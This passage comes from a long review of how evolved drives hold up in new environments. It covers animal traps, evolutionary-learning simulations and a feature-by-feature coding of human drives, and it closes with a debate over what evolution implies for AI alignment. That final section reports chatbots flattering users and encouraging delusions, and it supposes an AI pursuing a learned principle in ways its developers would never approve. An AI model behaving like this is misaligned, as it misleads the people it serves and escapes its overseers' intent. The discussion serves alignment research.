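Even an animal that experiences the result may draw the wrong conclusion from it. The gannet's meal is rewarding, so the bird learns to keep following boats. Plant-eating mammals are used to plants whose toxin content varies, so they may mistake a series of bad meals for ordinary bad luck. Repeated loud noises can strengthen a startle reaction when it should fade.

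Learning sometimes works. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, can learn to avoid large cane toads after eating a small one, which tastes bad immediately but doesn't kill them. The frog and the gannet get no such warning. The animal evidence therefore supports the prediction that learning helps when feedback on the target is fast and clear, and counts against the simpler idea that drives involving more learning generalize better.

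The review doesn't show how often each outcome occurs. Its cases illustrate a framework, and an animal that quickly learned to avoid a new danger is less likely to attract a conservation biologist's attention than one that is dying out. The review also deliberately leaves out most learning from others, which is where people differ most from frogs. People can find out that sugar can contribute to diabetes without developing it themselves, because doctors have kept records of other people. Those records supply the missing feedback, but a sugary drink still tastes just as good, much as discarded fish still taste good to gannets.

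### Brain size and survival in new places

If learning helps animals cope with new conditions in general, species with larger brains might do better when people move them. People have released birds outside their native ranges for centuries, and only some species have established themselves. In 2005 the ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues reported on more than 600 such introductions. Birds with large brains for their body size tended to be more successful, which the researchers attributed to a greater readiness to invent new behaviour, such as new ways of feeding.

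The pattern doesn't hold in every group. In 2007 John Drake found that the success of introduced fish was associated with fecundity and parental investment but not with brain size. Success also depends on things that have little to do with the animal's mind, including how many individuals people release.

More basically, survival in a new country depends on all of an animal's traits together, so it is weak evidence about any particular human drive. A clever bird might establish itself despite misjudging much of what it meets. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes learning ability alone as a poor predictor of which species will adjust, and mentions humans as a flexible species still trapped by its appetites for sugar and fat.

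### Evolving a drive in a computer

A simulation of evolved drives usually has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated animal, or agent, lives a single life. It has a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and it learns to act in ways that bring higher numbers. In the outer loop, agents that survive and reproduce pass on their reward functions with small random changes. Selection therefore favors reward functions that increase fitness, but each agent learns to seek reward even when doing so doesn't increase its fitness.

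An evolved reward function can become worse at promoting fitness even if the landscape stays the same. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that other agents are part of each agent's environment. As those agents learn and evolve, the reward function that would best promote fitness also changes, so evolution never settles on a final one.

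David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early simulation of this kind in 1991, which Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two small neural networks. An evaluation network scored the agent's current situation, and its settings stayed fixed from birth, like an inborn drive. An action network chose the next move, and learning adjusted it to favour moves that raised the score. Agents that ate enough could reproduce, and the simulation had no other measure of fitness.

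In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest before dying out. Populations with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. In early generations, nearly all agents inherited a similar liking for being near food, but their inborn tendency to move towards it varied. Later, agents approached food from birth, and the genes for liking it had begun to vary.

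Ackley and Littman interpreted the reversal as an instance of the *Baldwin effect*, in which a skill that animals first had to learn becomes inborn because learning it kept them alive until the inborn version evolved. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had demonstrated the effect in a simpler model. Each of their networks had 20 switches, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings worked. Genes fixed some switches and left others open, and each network got 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. A network with ten switches fixed correctly and ten open has 1,024 combinations to try, so it will probably succeed and pass on correct switches to its offspring. Evolution produced networks whose 20 switches were all correct from birth when the networks could guess, but never when they couldn't.

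The later generations of Ackley and Littman's agents may have been less adaptable than they looked. They found food by habit, and their liking for it had become less uniform. If the habit had stopped working, many might have lacked a reliable drive to help them learn a new one. This is speculative, since the genetic change is the only evidence for it, and Mitchell and Forrest note that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. Still, a drive might weaken unnoticed while the behaviour it once produced continues.

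The report of the original experiment included no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and ran each design 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. They also tried agents that followed a short list of adjustable if–then rules instead of using neural networks.

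| Design | Mean survival with neural networks (steps) | Mean survival with rules (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Random walk | 864 | – |

The order is the same as in 1991, but adding evolution to learning helped only modestly. Neural networks that evolved without learning did slightly worse than agents that wandered at random. Half of those network populations had died out by step 748, so selection had little time to act. Rules with learning alone outlasted networks with both learning and evolution, so the choice between networks and rules mattered more than whether evolution was switched on. A single simulated design is therefore weak evidence for any general lesson about learning and evolution.

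### Which rewards evolution should favour

Ackley and Littman let reward functions evolve, while Singh, Lewis and colleagues searched for good ones directly in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In their first experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box could contain food, but the food escaped if the agent didn't eat it immediately after opening the box. Fitness was the amount the agent ate in its lifetime, and the researchers tested 54,000 reward functions to see which produced the highest fitness.

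The best reward function favoured opening boxes as well as eating, although the obvious choice would be to reward eating alone. This mattered most when the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Agents with the best function learned where the boxes were and how to work them by opening empty ones during those steps, so they could get food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best eating-only function tended to wait beside one box until it closed. Some other reward functions produced even more box-opening, but their agents didn't stop to eat.

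Opening empty boxes for half a lifetime was useful only because food came later in every life that the search included. If the food had never come, the behavior would have been a misfire. So although conditions changed during the agents' lives, the experiment doesn't show how an evolved drive works after a change that never occurred during selection, such as the arrival of sweeteners or contraception.

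The second experiment shows why a reward for the target itself can be a poor drive. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that stayed hidden until the bird reached it. After the bird ate, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating caught about 1 worm on average. A bird that moved at random caught about 61, and one with the best reward function caught 409. The best function gave a small weight to eating (0.147) and a large one to doing things the bird had not done recently (0.989).

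The bird that cared only about eating got stuck because it learned as if everything relevant were visible, so it expected food where it had found food before. A bird that also liked novelty kept moving. Singh and colleagues conclude that inborn rewards often make up for the learner's limitations. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that wanting as many descendants as possible would work better than wanting food and sex, but only for someone who fully understood how the world works.

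If that is right, making the learner better can make a drive less useful. A bird that remembered which corridors it had already searched would have much less need for a strong taste for novelty, and might waste time on it. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, but a drive could lose its function this way without any new food, fake or predator.

Their results also suggest a problem with crediting lifetime learning for a drive's success. In the box experiment, the positions of the boxes changed from one life to the next and the agents had to learn them, while the need to open boxes never varied and was built into the reward. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* similarly predicts that very slow change will favour fixed traits and that change within a lifetime will favour learning. Human drives that depend heavily on learning may therefore be those whose targets already varied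 a lot among our ancestors. For example, what won respect probably differed more between bands of foragers than what tasted sweet. If the desire for esteem works better in modern conditions, the reason might be that its targets varied in the past, and its reliance on learning might be a result of that variation. A fair test of whether learning helps would compare drives whose targets varied to a similar degree in the past.

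### Fear of predators and of holes in the ground

Repeating a simulation can show whether the same conditions always produce the same drive. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated prey and predators that inherited rewards for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Each newborn learned its behaviour from scratch, guided by those rewards. The researchers ran the same simulation five times, each for nearly 500 generations of prey.

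A reward for eating evolved in every run. Fear of predators, meaning a negative reward for seeing one, was common but not universal. In two of the five runs, most prey evolved a *positive* reward for seeing predators, together with a strong liking for the sight of other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that living in groups had made individual avoidance less necessary. In another run, prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One stayed in larger groups. The other, which eventually became more numerous, kept more to itself and turned away from predators more sharply.

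A drive that looks indispensable may be only one of several that could have worked, and which one evolves can depend on chance. Because human evolution happened only once, we can't tell from the result alone whether our social drives were the only ones that could have worked, or whether others would have worked as well as ours do in cities and on the internet.

Stronger predators produced stronger fear. When the researchers replaced predators with pits that didn't move, fear of the pits did not evolve. This was despite the fact that falling in took away 10 units of energy, and prey in the main experiment typically had only 10 to 20. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunters played a special part in the evolution of fear, which would fit with people reacting more readily to animals than to motionless hazards. However, the pits neither moved nor killed outright, and we can't tell from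 the experiment which of these differences from predators mattered. Five runs are also too few to estimate how often each outcome would occur.

### Keeping a caregiver's values

None of these simulations let a drive evolve and then moved the agents into an environment that was absent during their evolution. A different kind of experiment removes another person's approval, on which the agent's behaviour had depended. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) wanted to explain why children keep doing what their parents praised when the parents are no longer there.

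The agent moved around a small grid with a few obstacles and a green square. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward and gained 0.4 points from a simulated caregiver's approval each time it reached the square, so four steps followed by approval earned a net 0.22 points. The caregiver was present for 6,000 rounds, and the agent got steadily better at finding the square. After the caregiver left, moving only lost points, and an ordinary learning agent soon stopped going to the square.

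The researchers gave another agent a second network that learned to predict how much the caregiver would approve of each action. When the caregiver left, this prediction replaced the missing approval. The agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The learned reward also helped in harder settings. When agents that had grown up with one obstacle moved to grids with five, those that could keep learning from their internal reward did better than agents whose behaviour was frozen when the caregiver left, and about as well as agents that still had a caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learned reward might carry over better than learned behaviour because an agent has to get a whole sequence of moves right to behave well in a new grid, whereas the internal reward only has to recognize a good move when it happens. Agents also internalized the reward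 in a version where the caregiver approved when a second player reached the square, which that player could do only after the agent had moved a boulder out of the way.

Internalization went wrong when the second network had learned from only a twelfth as much approval. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose but it reached the square less often. Its learned picture of what the caregiver wanted was inconsistent, so it could score well by moving in loops that didn't lead to the square. Continued learning caused the decline by making the agent better at satisfying a mistaken reward. An agent that kept its old habits would presumably have gone on reaching the square for longer.

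In the main experiment, each doubling of the amount of approval cut the network's prediction error about tenfold. If that trend held at low amounts, a twelfth of the approval would make the error several thousand times larger.

This gives some support to the idea that social reinforcement makes a drive last only if the learner comes to want the approved thing itself, and not just the approval. It resembles Byrnes's account of how imagined approval becomes rewarding. But the researchers built the second network into the agent, so the experiment shows that such a mechanism would work, not that children have one. The caregiver was also unusually reliable, since it could always see the target and never rewarded anything else. After the caregiver left, the agent was alone, whereas people who leave home usually find friends, colleagues and partners who continue to approve and disapprove, and who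 might correct or replace a misunderstood value.

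## The human cases compared feature by feature

Comparing many drives might help separate the effects of the four features, but someone first has to decide which drives to count, what each one is for and how well it works now.

### Scores for seven goals

The blogger dynomight made up scores out of 10 to compare how strongly people pursue seven goals now with how strongly their ancestors did. The scores average 8.2. The goals come from a list by the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues, who revised Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs using evolutionary theory.

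| Goal | Score | dynomight's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Status and esteem | 10 | People have not lost interest, and may care more than their ancestors did |
| Bodily needs | 9.5 | People still avoid freezing and starving, but most don't eat very well |
| Self-protection | 9 | People avoid drowning and beatings, but could do more about risks such as traffic |
| Finding mates | 8 | Technology offers substitutes, and many other activities compete |
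| Keeping mates | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but nobody knows how this compares with ancestral bands |
| Parenting | 7 | Births have fallen, but many people go to great lengths to have children |
| Affiliation | 6 | Most adults could make more friends, but television and other substitutes reduce the need |

Survey data give a different order. Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, asked 15,915 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about a similar set of goals. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, keeping a partner averaged 5.69 and caring for family 5.66. Getting along in groups came next at 4.98, followed by status at 4.60 and self-protection at 4.59. Finding a mate came last, at 3.41. *Family Matters*, using data from 27 societies, also found that people put family well above finding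 a mate.

In the survey, status ranked below affiliation, although dynomight scored status highest and affiliation lowest. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the survey asked how much people care about each goal now, not whether they care less than foragers did. Some people may also dislike admitting that they want status, and the respondents were mostly young adults who were easy to recruit, including many students. Neither source measures anything beyond persistence.

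The average depends on which list of goals is used, and *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* describes several competing lists. One, by the psychologist Daphne Bugental, has only five domains, including fair exchange between equals, and scoring those domains would give a different average.

### Deciding what each drive is for

Choosing a drive's target after seeing how people behave "paints the target around the arrow", as dynomight puts it. This risk is most obvious for esteem. Evolutionary theory defines inclusive fitness independently of what people do, so it is easy to see when they fail to maximize it. But a commenter on *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* said they had never seen anyone define status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it.

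dynomight's rule of counting only targets that mattered for ancestral reproduction works well for thirst. It works badly for empathy with strangers, since foragers spent most of their time among people they knew. If empathy evolved to help members of one's own band, then a donation to earthquake victims on another continent is a misfire, however admirable. If it evolved to earn a reputation for kindness, the same donation may be a success.

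dynomight also treats successes as better evidence than failures. If people still pursue something that mattered to their ancestors, then evolution was able to produce a lasting drive for it. If they don't, perhaps evolution couldn't, or perhaps the goal never mattered enough for selection to favour it strongly.

### Twelve drives

The codes in the next two tables are the author's judgements, not published measurements. They are based on the experiments and records already described where these exist, and on everyday observation otherwise. A question mark means a reasonable person could easily choose a different code.

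| Drive | Target | Abstract target | Lifetime learning | Social reinforcement | Tie to perception | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Enough water in the body | Low | Low | Low | High | Concentrated blood sets it off, with no need for teaching or praise |
| Hunger | Enough food | Low | Low | Low? | High | The body signals the need, though customs affect when and what people eat |
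| Sweet taste | Energy | Low | Low? | Low? | High | A single receptor detects sweetness, but early diet affects how much children like |
| Fear of injury | Avoiding bodily harm | High? | High? | High? | High | Danger takes many forms and parents teach some fears, but a sight or sound is enough to set it off |
| Disgust | Avoiding infection | High | High | High | High? | Contamination is an idea that people partly learn from others, but appearance alone can trigger disgust |
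| Sex | Conception | Low | Low? | High | High | Bodies and faces arouse desire, and other people approve or disapprove strongly |
| Care of children | Children who survive and thrive | High? | High | High | Low? | Parents learn what helps; a baby's cry is a fixed trigger, but they also watch how the child is doing |
| Incest avoidance | Not having children with close relatives | Low? | High | High | High | Kinship is abstract, but the cues are simple; children learn whom to avoid, and the taboo adds pressure |
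| Friendship | Dependable allies | High | High | High | Low? | Friends vary and people learn whom to trust, though familiar faces on a screen may partly satisfy them |
| Esteem | Respect that brings help and deference | High | High | High | Low? | What earns respect varies between groups, though smiles and praise may be fixed triggers |
| Empathy with strangers | Unclear | High | High? | High | Low? | People respond to news of suffering they can't see, and others praise them for it |
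| Drug reward | None of its own | Low | Low? | High? | High | The drug acts on reward circuits directly; friends may encourage its use and families discourage it |

The low code for learning in sweet taste is open to doubt. According to *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life*, people learn in infancy and early childhood how much sweetness they find pleasant.

| Drive | Persistence | Function | Fitness | Reasons |
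|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Yes | Yes | Yes | People drink when they need water, and would die if they didn't |
| Hunger | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | It prevents starvation but not overeating |
| Sweet taste | Yes | No? | Unknown | Sweeteners supply almost no energy, though sugar supplies plenty |
| Fear of injury | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | People with little anxiety have more fatal accidents, but false alarms are common |
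| Disgust | Yes | No? | Unknown | People reject harmless things, and there is little evidence about everyday protection |
| Sex | Yes | No | Unknown | Contraception and pornography separate pleasure from conception |
| Care of children | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Parents still help their children do well, but small families don't lead to more descendants |
| Incest avoidance | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Siblings seldom have children together, though the taboo may be the reason |
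| Friendship | Yes? | Yes? | Unknown | Friends still help each other, but people may put less effort into making them |
| Esteem | Yes | Yes? | Unknown | Respect still brings help and opportunities, but its target is easy to redefine |
| Empathy with strangers | Yes | Yes? | Unknown | People do help strangers, which is a success only if that was the target |
| Drug reward | Yes | No | Unknown | Drugs give the reward without food, water or anything else the body needs |

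This comparison judges generalization by function. All twelve drives persist to some degree, so persistence can't show which features predicted generalization, and for most drives nobody has the records needed to judge fitness.

Fear is coded "yes" for function because it still prevents injuries, and the code does not measure how many false alarms it produces. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people who are unusually unlikely to become anxious survive less well than people in the middle of the range, partly because they have more fatal accidents in early adulthood. But about 15 percent of people have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives, and *Evolutionary psychiatry* attributes much needless suffering to defences that evolved to be oversensitive and now operate in much safer surroundings.

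The pandemic supplied some evidence against coding disgust as "no". When Pick and colleagues repeated their survey in 2020, concern about avoiding disease had risen from 4.02 to 4.61, the largest change in any motive. It rose from 4.05 to 5.13 in the United States and from 3.55 to 5.07 in Brazil, but hardly changed in China or Spain. Different people answered each time, and concern about disease isn't the same as disgust or successful protection. Still, many people apparently became more cautious about a virus they couldn't see.

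### Testing the four features

Counting the doubtful codes as if they were certain gives the following result:

| Feature | Kept their function when coded high | Kept their function when coded low |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractness of target | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Lifetime learning | 6 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Social reinforcement | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Tie to perception | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |

Abstractness does not reliably predict whether a drive generalizes. Thirst and hunger are among the most concrete drives and require little learning, yet people still drink and eat enough to live. The needs for air and warmth, which dynomight includes among bodily needs, would be two other concrete drives that generalized. And if disgust really fails, an abstract target does not guarantee success.

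Abstract targets may still help drives generalize, at least among drives that depend heavily on learning. The table can't test this because its only heavily learned drive with a concrete target is incest avoidance. The codes for abstractness and learning agree for eleven of the twelve drives, so evidence for one is nearly always evidence for the other. Adding more abstract drives would do little to separate the two features if, as Alex Turner's argument implies, almost all abstract drives are learned.

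Social reinforcement made no difference, since two-thirds of the drives kept their function whether it was coded high or low. This fits the prediction that approval improves function only when it follows the target, so a better code would record who approves. For example, people who take drugs may be encouraged by others who take them too.

All four drives loosely tied to perception kept their function, but all four also involve other people and have abstract, heavily learned targets. Among the eight closely tied drives, one of the two abstract ones and three of the six concrete ones kept their function. Abstractness therefore made no difference in this table once the tie to perception was the same, but with only two abstract drives in the comparison, this is almost no evidence.

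We also can't easily tell how closely a drive is tied to perception until someone produces a fake. *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* imagines two kinds of people, one that recognizes water by its smell and another by its feel. They behave identically until they find something that smells like water but doesn't feel like it, which only the first kind drinks. The essay argues that people have one particular way of detecting status, out of several that evolution might have produced, and that much of modern life results from it. The drive for esteem may look loosely tied to perception only because no fake has yet been good enough to reveal what people respond to.

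### Other possible predictors

Another possible predictor is whether the drive responds to whether its goal was met. Thirst does, since it returns if the blood stays concentrated, and so does hunger, though slowly. Parents see whether their children are well, friends find out whether they can rely on each other, and people who seek esteem notice how others treat them. All five of these drives kept their function, compared with three of the other seven. A commenter on dynomight's essay observes that most people would happily eat calorie-free sweets, and that society accepts a pill that allows sex without children. But most people would be horrified by a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child, since they seem to want the child and not merely the feelings.

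This predictor did best of those considered so far, but it is partly circular, because a drive that responds to its target will tend to deliver that target almost by definition. The predictor is still useful if researchers can show independently that the drive responds to its target, as they did for thirst by finding the sensors. Nobody has found anything comparable for friendship and esteem, so their classification rests on how people behave.

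Another possibility is that drives fail when their surroundings change the most. dynomight recommends judging evolution's success against the amount of change. Water has hardly changed, and most siblings still grow up together, while sweeteners, contraceptives and purified drugs are all new. The amount of change explains thirst better than abstractness does. But the ways of earning esteem have changed enormously, and the desire for esteem seems to have survived. Generalization may depend on whether the trigger still accompanies the target, not on how much everything else has changed.

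Measuring change is also difficult. *Mind the gap* (O, Aspden and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire on how far people's lives differ from ancestral ones. In a pilot study, 15 people rated whether 89 statements were good measures of how natural someone's surroundings were, and they rejected 88. The researchers suspected that the idea was too abstract for people who had not studied it, and relied mainly on experts instead. In the final study of 552 British residents, scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with how urban a person's area was, so living in a city is a poor measure of mismatch as the questionnaire defines it.

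A third possible predictor is whether a drive's mistakes used to do little harm. The signal detection model predicts many errors for sweet taste and disgust, and both are coded "no" for function. It also predicts many false alarms for fear, which is coded "yes". The difference comes partly from how function is judged, since Nesse's principle is that a system must raise frequent false alarms to miss few real dangers. Testing this predictor properly would require separate codes for false alarms and misses.

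The last feature is whether companies make money by supplying a drive's trigger without its target. Under a strict reading, they do so for sweet taste, sex, drug reward and friendship, if television counts as a substitute for friends. They don't make much money this way from the other eight drives, such as thirst. Only friendship kept its function among the first four drives, compared with seven of the other eight.

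Commercial history gives this idea some support. Indigenous Americans grew tobacco for centuries, but *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* dates widespread cigarette smoking in the United States to the late 1800s, when James Duke began selling cigarettes and his company automated the rolling. In *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) argue that cigarette and food companies have used similar methods to encourage overuse, such as adjusting the dose, delivering the reward faster and selling the product everywhere.

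If sellers matter, people with the same inherited appetite should fare differently in different markets. Fazzino, Summo and Pasqualone (2024), in *The Italian food environment may confer protection from hyper-palatable foods*, compared Italy with the United States. They counted a food as hyper-palatable if it combined fat with sugar, fat with salt, or starch with salt above certain thresholds. About 29 percent of foods in an Italian national database met the definition, compared with 62 percent in the United States at about the same time. Adult obesity rates were 10.4 percent in Italy and 42.2 percent in the United States, though this difference may also reflect that Italian towns are easier to walk in and Italians eat out less. Among similar products in shops, Italian cookies and cakes were less often hyper-palatable than American ones, but frozen pizzas and salty snacks nearly always met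 the definition in both countries.

In December 2025 the city attorney of San Francisco sued several large food companies, alleging that their goal was "hacking human biological instincts". In *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, Ludwig (2026) argues that this account is wrong about taste and omits the government's role. In 1990 the US government called on the industry to offer at least 5,000 processed products with less fat, and companies replaced the fat with starch and sugar. Ludwig also objects that "hyper-palatable" is circular, because researchers define such foods by nutrients linked to overeating and then explain the overeating by how good the foods taste. Bread and popcorn are fairly bland, yet people commonly binge on them.

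Ludwig proposes instead that processed carbohydrates digest too fast. In an experiment he describes, participants ate two meals with the same energy, nutrients and sweetness, but one contained rapidly digested carbohydrate. Four hours after that meal, they were hungrier than after the other, and a brain region involved in reward was more active. If he is right, sellers can profit from products that leave people hungry again sooner, without exaggerating any taste. That would weaken the idea that imitating a trigger is the main problem, but not the idea that sellers profit when people overeat.

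### How little twelve cases can show

If we count hunger as a failure because it leads people to overeat, five of the six abstract drives kept their function, compared with two of the six concrete ones. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time if abstractness had no effect. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the twelve drives succeed. Five of the successes are abstract in 90 of them, and six are abstract in another 6. A further 96 are at least as uneven in the opposite direction, so the two-sided *p*-value is (96 + 96) / 792, or about 0.24.

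Changing one or two doubtful codes changes the result considerably:

| Codes for function | Abstract drives | Concrete drives | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.55 |
| Hunger fails | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.24 |
| Disgust succeeds | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.18 |
| Hunger and incest avoidance fail | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.08 |
| Hunger fails and disgust succeeds | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.06 |

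Someone who wanted abstractness to matter could bring its p-value close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 with two easily defended changes. The results for the rival predictors are just as sensitive to such choices. The p-value is 0.08 for whether a drive checks the result and 0.07 for whether sellers supply the trigger without the target, but the latter rises to 0.22 if social media companies count as selling a substitute for esteem.

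A high *p*-value also does not show that a feature is irrelevant. Suppose that 5 in 6 abstract drives actually keep their function and only 1 in 3 concrete ones do. A sample of six of each would give a *p*-value below 0.05 only about 15 percent of the time. Detecting the difference 80 percent of the time would take roughly 18 drives of each kind, and people probably do not have 36 separate drives.

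Testing several predictors on the same drives makes a false positive more likely. If eight independent predictors had no effect, at least one could still reach a p-value of 0.08 or lower up to about half the time. The author also knew how each drive had turned out when coding its features, which could have unintentionally biased the codes. A better test would have one group of people rate the features from descriptions of forager life and another rate modern outcomes, with neither group knowing the hypothesis.

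The test also assumes the drives are separate cases, but several aren't. Sweet taste is part of what guides hunger. Drugs act on reward circuits that serve food and water, so drug reward is arguably a way for other drives to fail rather than a drive itself. In a reply to critics, *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra-Processed Food Policy* (2026), Gearhardt and colleagues argue that some processed foods are addictive. They point out that experts classed nicotine and cocaine as merely "habituating" for decades because neither fitted a definition of addiction modelled on opioids. If some processed foods are addictive, hunger and drug reward are even harder to separate. Friendship and esteem may also share a single source of reward, if Steven Byrnes is right about approval.

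Changes in people's surroundings also tend to occur together. In the British questionnaire, people whose diets were further from ancestral ones tended to be less active (a correlation of 0.43) and to have less social support (0.29). A single way of life might therefore cause two drives to fail in the same person, even if the drives have nothing else in common.

Merging sweet taste with hunger and friendship with esteem, and leaving out drug reward, reduces the twelve drives to nine. If hunger counts as a success, four of the five abstract drives and three of the four concrete ones kept their function, so the two groups barely differ.

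## Predictions for trained AI, and whether the comparison is fair

Twelve human drives were too few to show which features help a drive generalize. Researchers could test these features much more easily in AI, because they can train many models and vary one feature at a time. But several people who have thought hard about comparing human evolution with AI training doubt that evolution gives any reason to expect a particular result in AI.

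Most of the dispute is about the *sharp left turn*, a scenario that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in 2022. In this scenario, an AI rapidly becomes capable in many fields at once, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it fails to carry over. His main precedent is that people learned to reason about genetic fitness without starting to pursue it.

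### The sweetener argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares extended the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is the sweetener sucralose, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say people like junk food because genes could link reward to taste more easily than to nutrition. They expect AI training, too, to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour in the short run.

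Their AI example is flattery. A model that tries to help people can earn the same ratings as one that tries to make people say it helped, so the ratings don't determine which one developers get. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares points out that chatbots know they should tell a user with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep. In actual conversations, they have sometimes encouraged the delusions.

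If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training will often produce dispositions that respond to simple cues, even when developers want something abstract. Approval will make this worse when the people giving it can't tell whether the model helped. A model's ability to explain a principle will also be poor evidence that the model acts on it.

The sweetener example shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. Thirst has an equally simple trigger and still works, and sucralose has not displaced sugar. Soares makes a stronger point about evidence. Our ancestors would have had plenty of children whether they cared about reproduction itself or only about things that led to it. Similarly, a model could behave well in training because it cares about the right thing or because it cares about something correlated with it. Only situations where these two motives would lead to different behaviour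 can show which one the model has.

### Are modern people a separate training run?

Quintin Pope thinks evolution and AI training work too differently for human evolution to serve as a precedent for AI. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) describes human evolution as slow selection of genes combined with fast learning in each brain. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. When people die, their learning is lost except for what others learned from them. AI developers instead adjust the weights of the model they intend to use.

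Pope therefore rejects the usual comparison between ancestral and modern humans. Modern people grew up with supermarkets and phones, so in AI terms they are a separate training run, not people trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Pope compares learning about AI from evolution to studying the exploding cars of EVO-Inc., an imaginary company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn almost nothing from its failures.

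If ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, the misfires of sweet taste show what happens when the same inborn rewards train a brain on new experiences. The closest AI parallel would be reusing one reward system to train a second model on different tasks. Sweet taste would then tell us little about how a finished model handles unfamiliar prompts. Pope considers learning within a single human life a better guide to AI. That would give more weight to cases such as sibling aversion, which forms in childhood and lasts into adulthood.

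The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, we would surely find that somewhat reassuring about AI, so the actual history should worry us at least a little.

Pope replied that human history would have gone this way whether or not evolution and AI share some general cause of sharp left turns. Suppose such a cause has a prior probability of 20 percent and would have made the human outcome certain. If the outcome was also certain without it, as Pope thinks, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 percent. If the outcome had only a 50 percent chance without it, the ratio is 2, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:2 and the probability to 33 percent.

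Mowshowitz's other reply matters more for the four features. If modern people turned out differently because they were trained differently, then what a mind pursues depends heavily on the details of its training, which AI developers keep changing. A feature that helps a disposition survive unfamiliar prompts might therefore do nothing to protect it from the next round of training.

Pope is more optimistic about later changes too. He lists eight alignment techniques (ways of making models behave as intended) and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the techniques to conflict catastrophically with any of the advances, although developers might have to adjust some settings. If that holds for future advances, nearly every disposition would last, so the four features should make little difference. Mowshowitz objects that those models had roughly similar abilities, whereas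 the worry is about much more capable ones.

### Same drives, different consequences

Kaj Sotala argues that human evolution is, if anything, mildly encouraging, because most people still want the particular things that selection made them want. Selection also favoured different traits at different times, whereas developers can reward the same behaviour throughout training, so an AI's dispositions might be even more durable than ours.

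A common reply is that the drives stayed the same while their consequences changed. *The Standard Analogy* cites parental love, whose connection to fitness has weakened in industrial societies as people gained more ways to look after those they love. Sotala accepts that behaviour can drift from its original purpose when conditions change. The disagreement is over whether we should expect an AI's behaviour to drift so far that its developers wouldn't recognize it.

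One commenter on Sotala's essay argued that the desire for knowledge leaves nearly every choice of action open, unlike the drive to breathe, which leaves almost none. People have always felt curiosity, altruism and fear of death, but for most of history they could not eradicate a disease. Those same drives later led them to eradicate smallpox. An abstract drive can therefore persist, and even achieve its target, through actions that nobody could have predicted from earlier behaviour, which complicates the case for abstract targets.

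An AI that has learned a principle such as "protect people from harm" might likewise keep following it in ways its developers would never have approved. A disposition based on narrow examples would be more predictable, but might not apply in new situations. Tests of abstractness therefore need to record models' actions and their results, as well as whether the models still endorse the principle.

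Jacob Cannell goes further than Sotala in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), calling humans an enormous success by evolution's standard, more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. A commenter objects that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, even if they shrink the whole population, and that many people knowingly pass up chances to spread their own. Whoever is right, we can't learn from a single verdict on the whole species which features of a drive matter.

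### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

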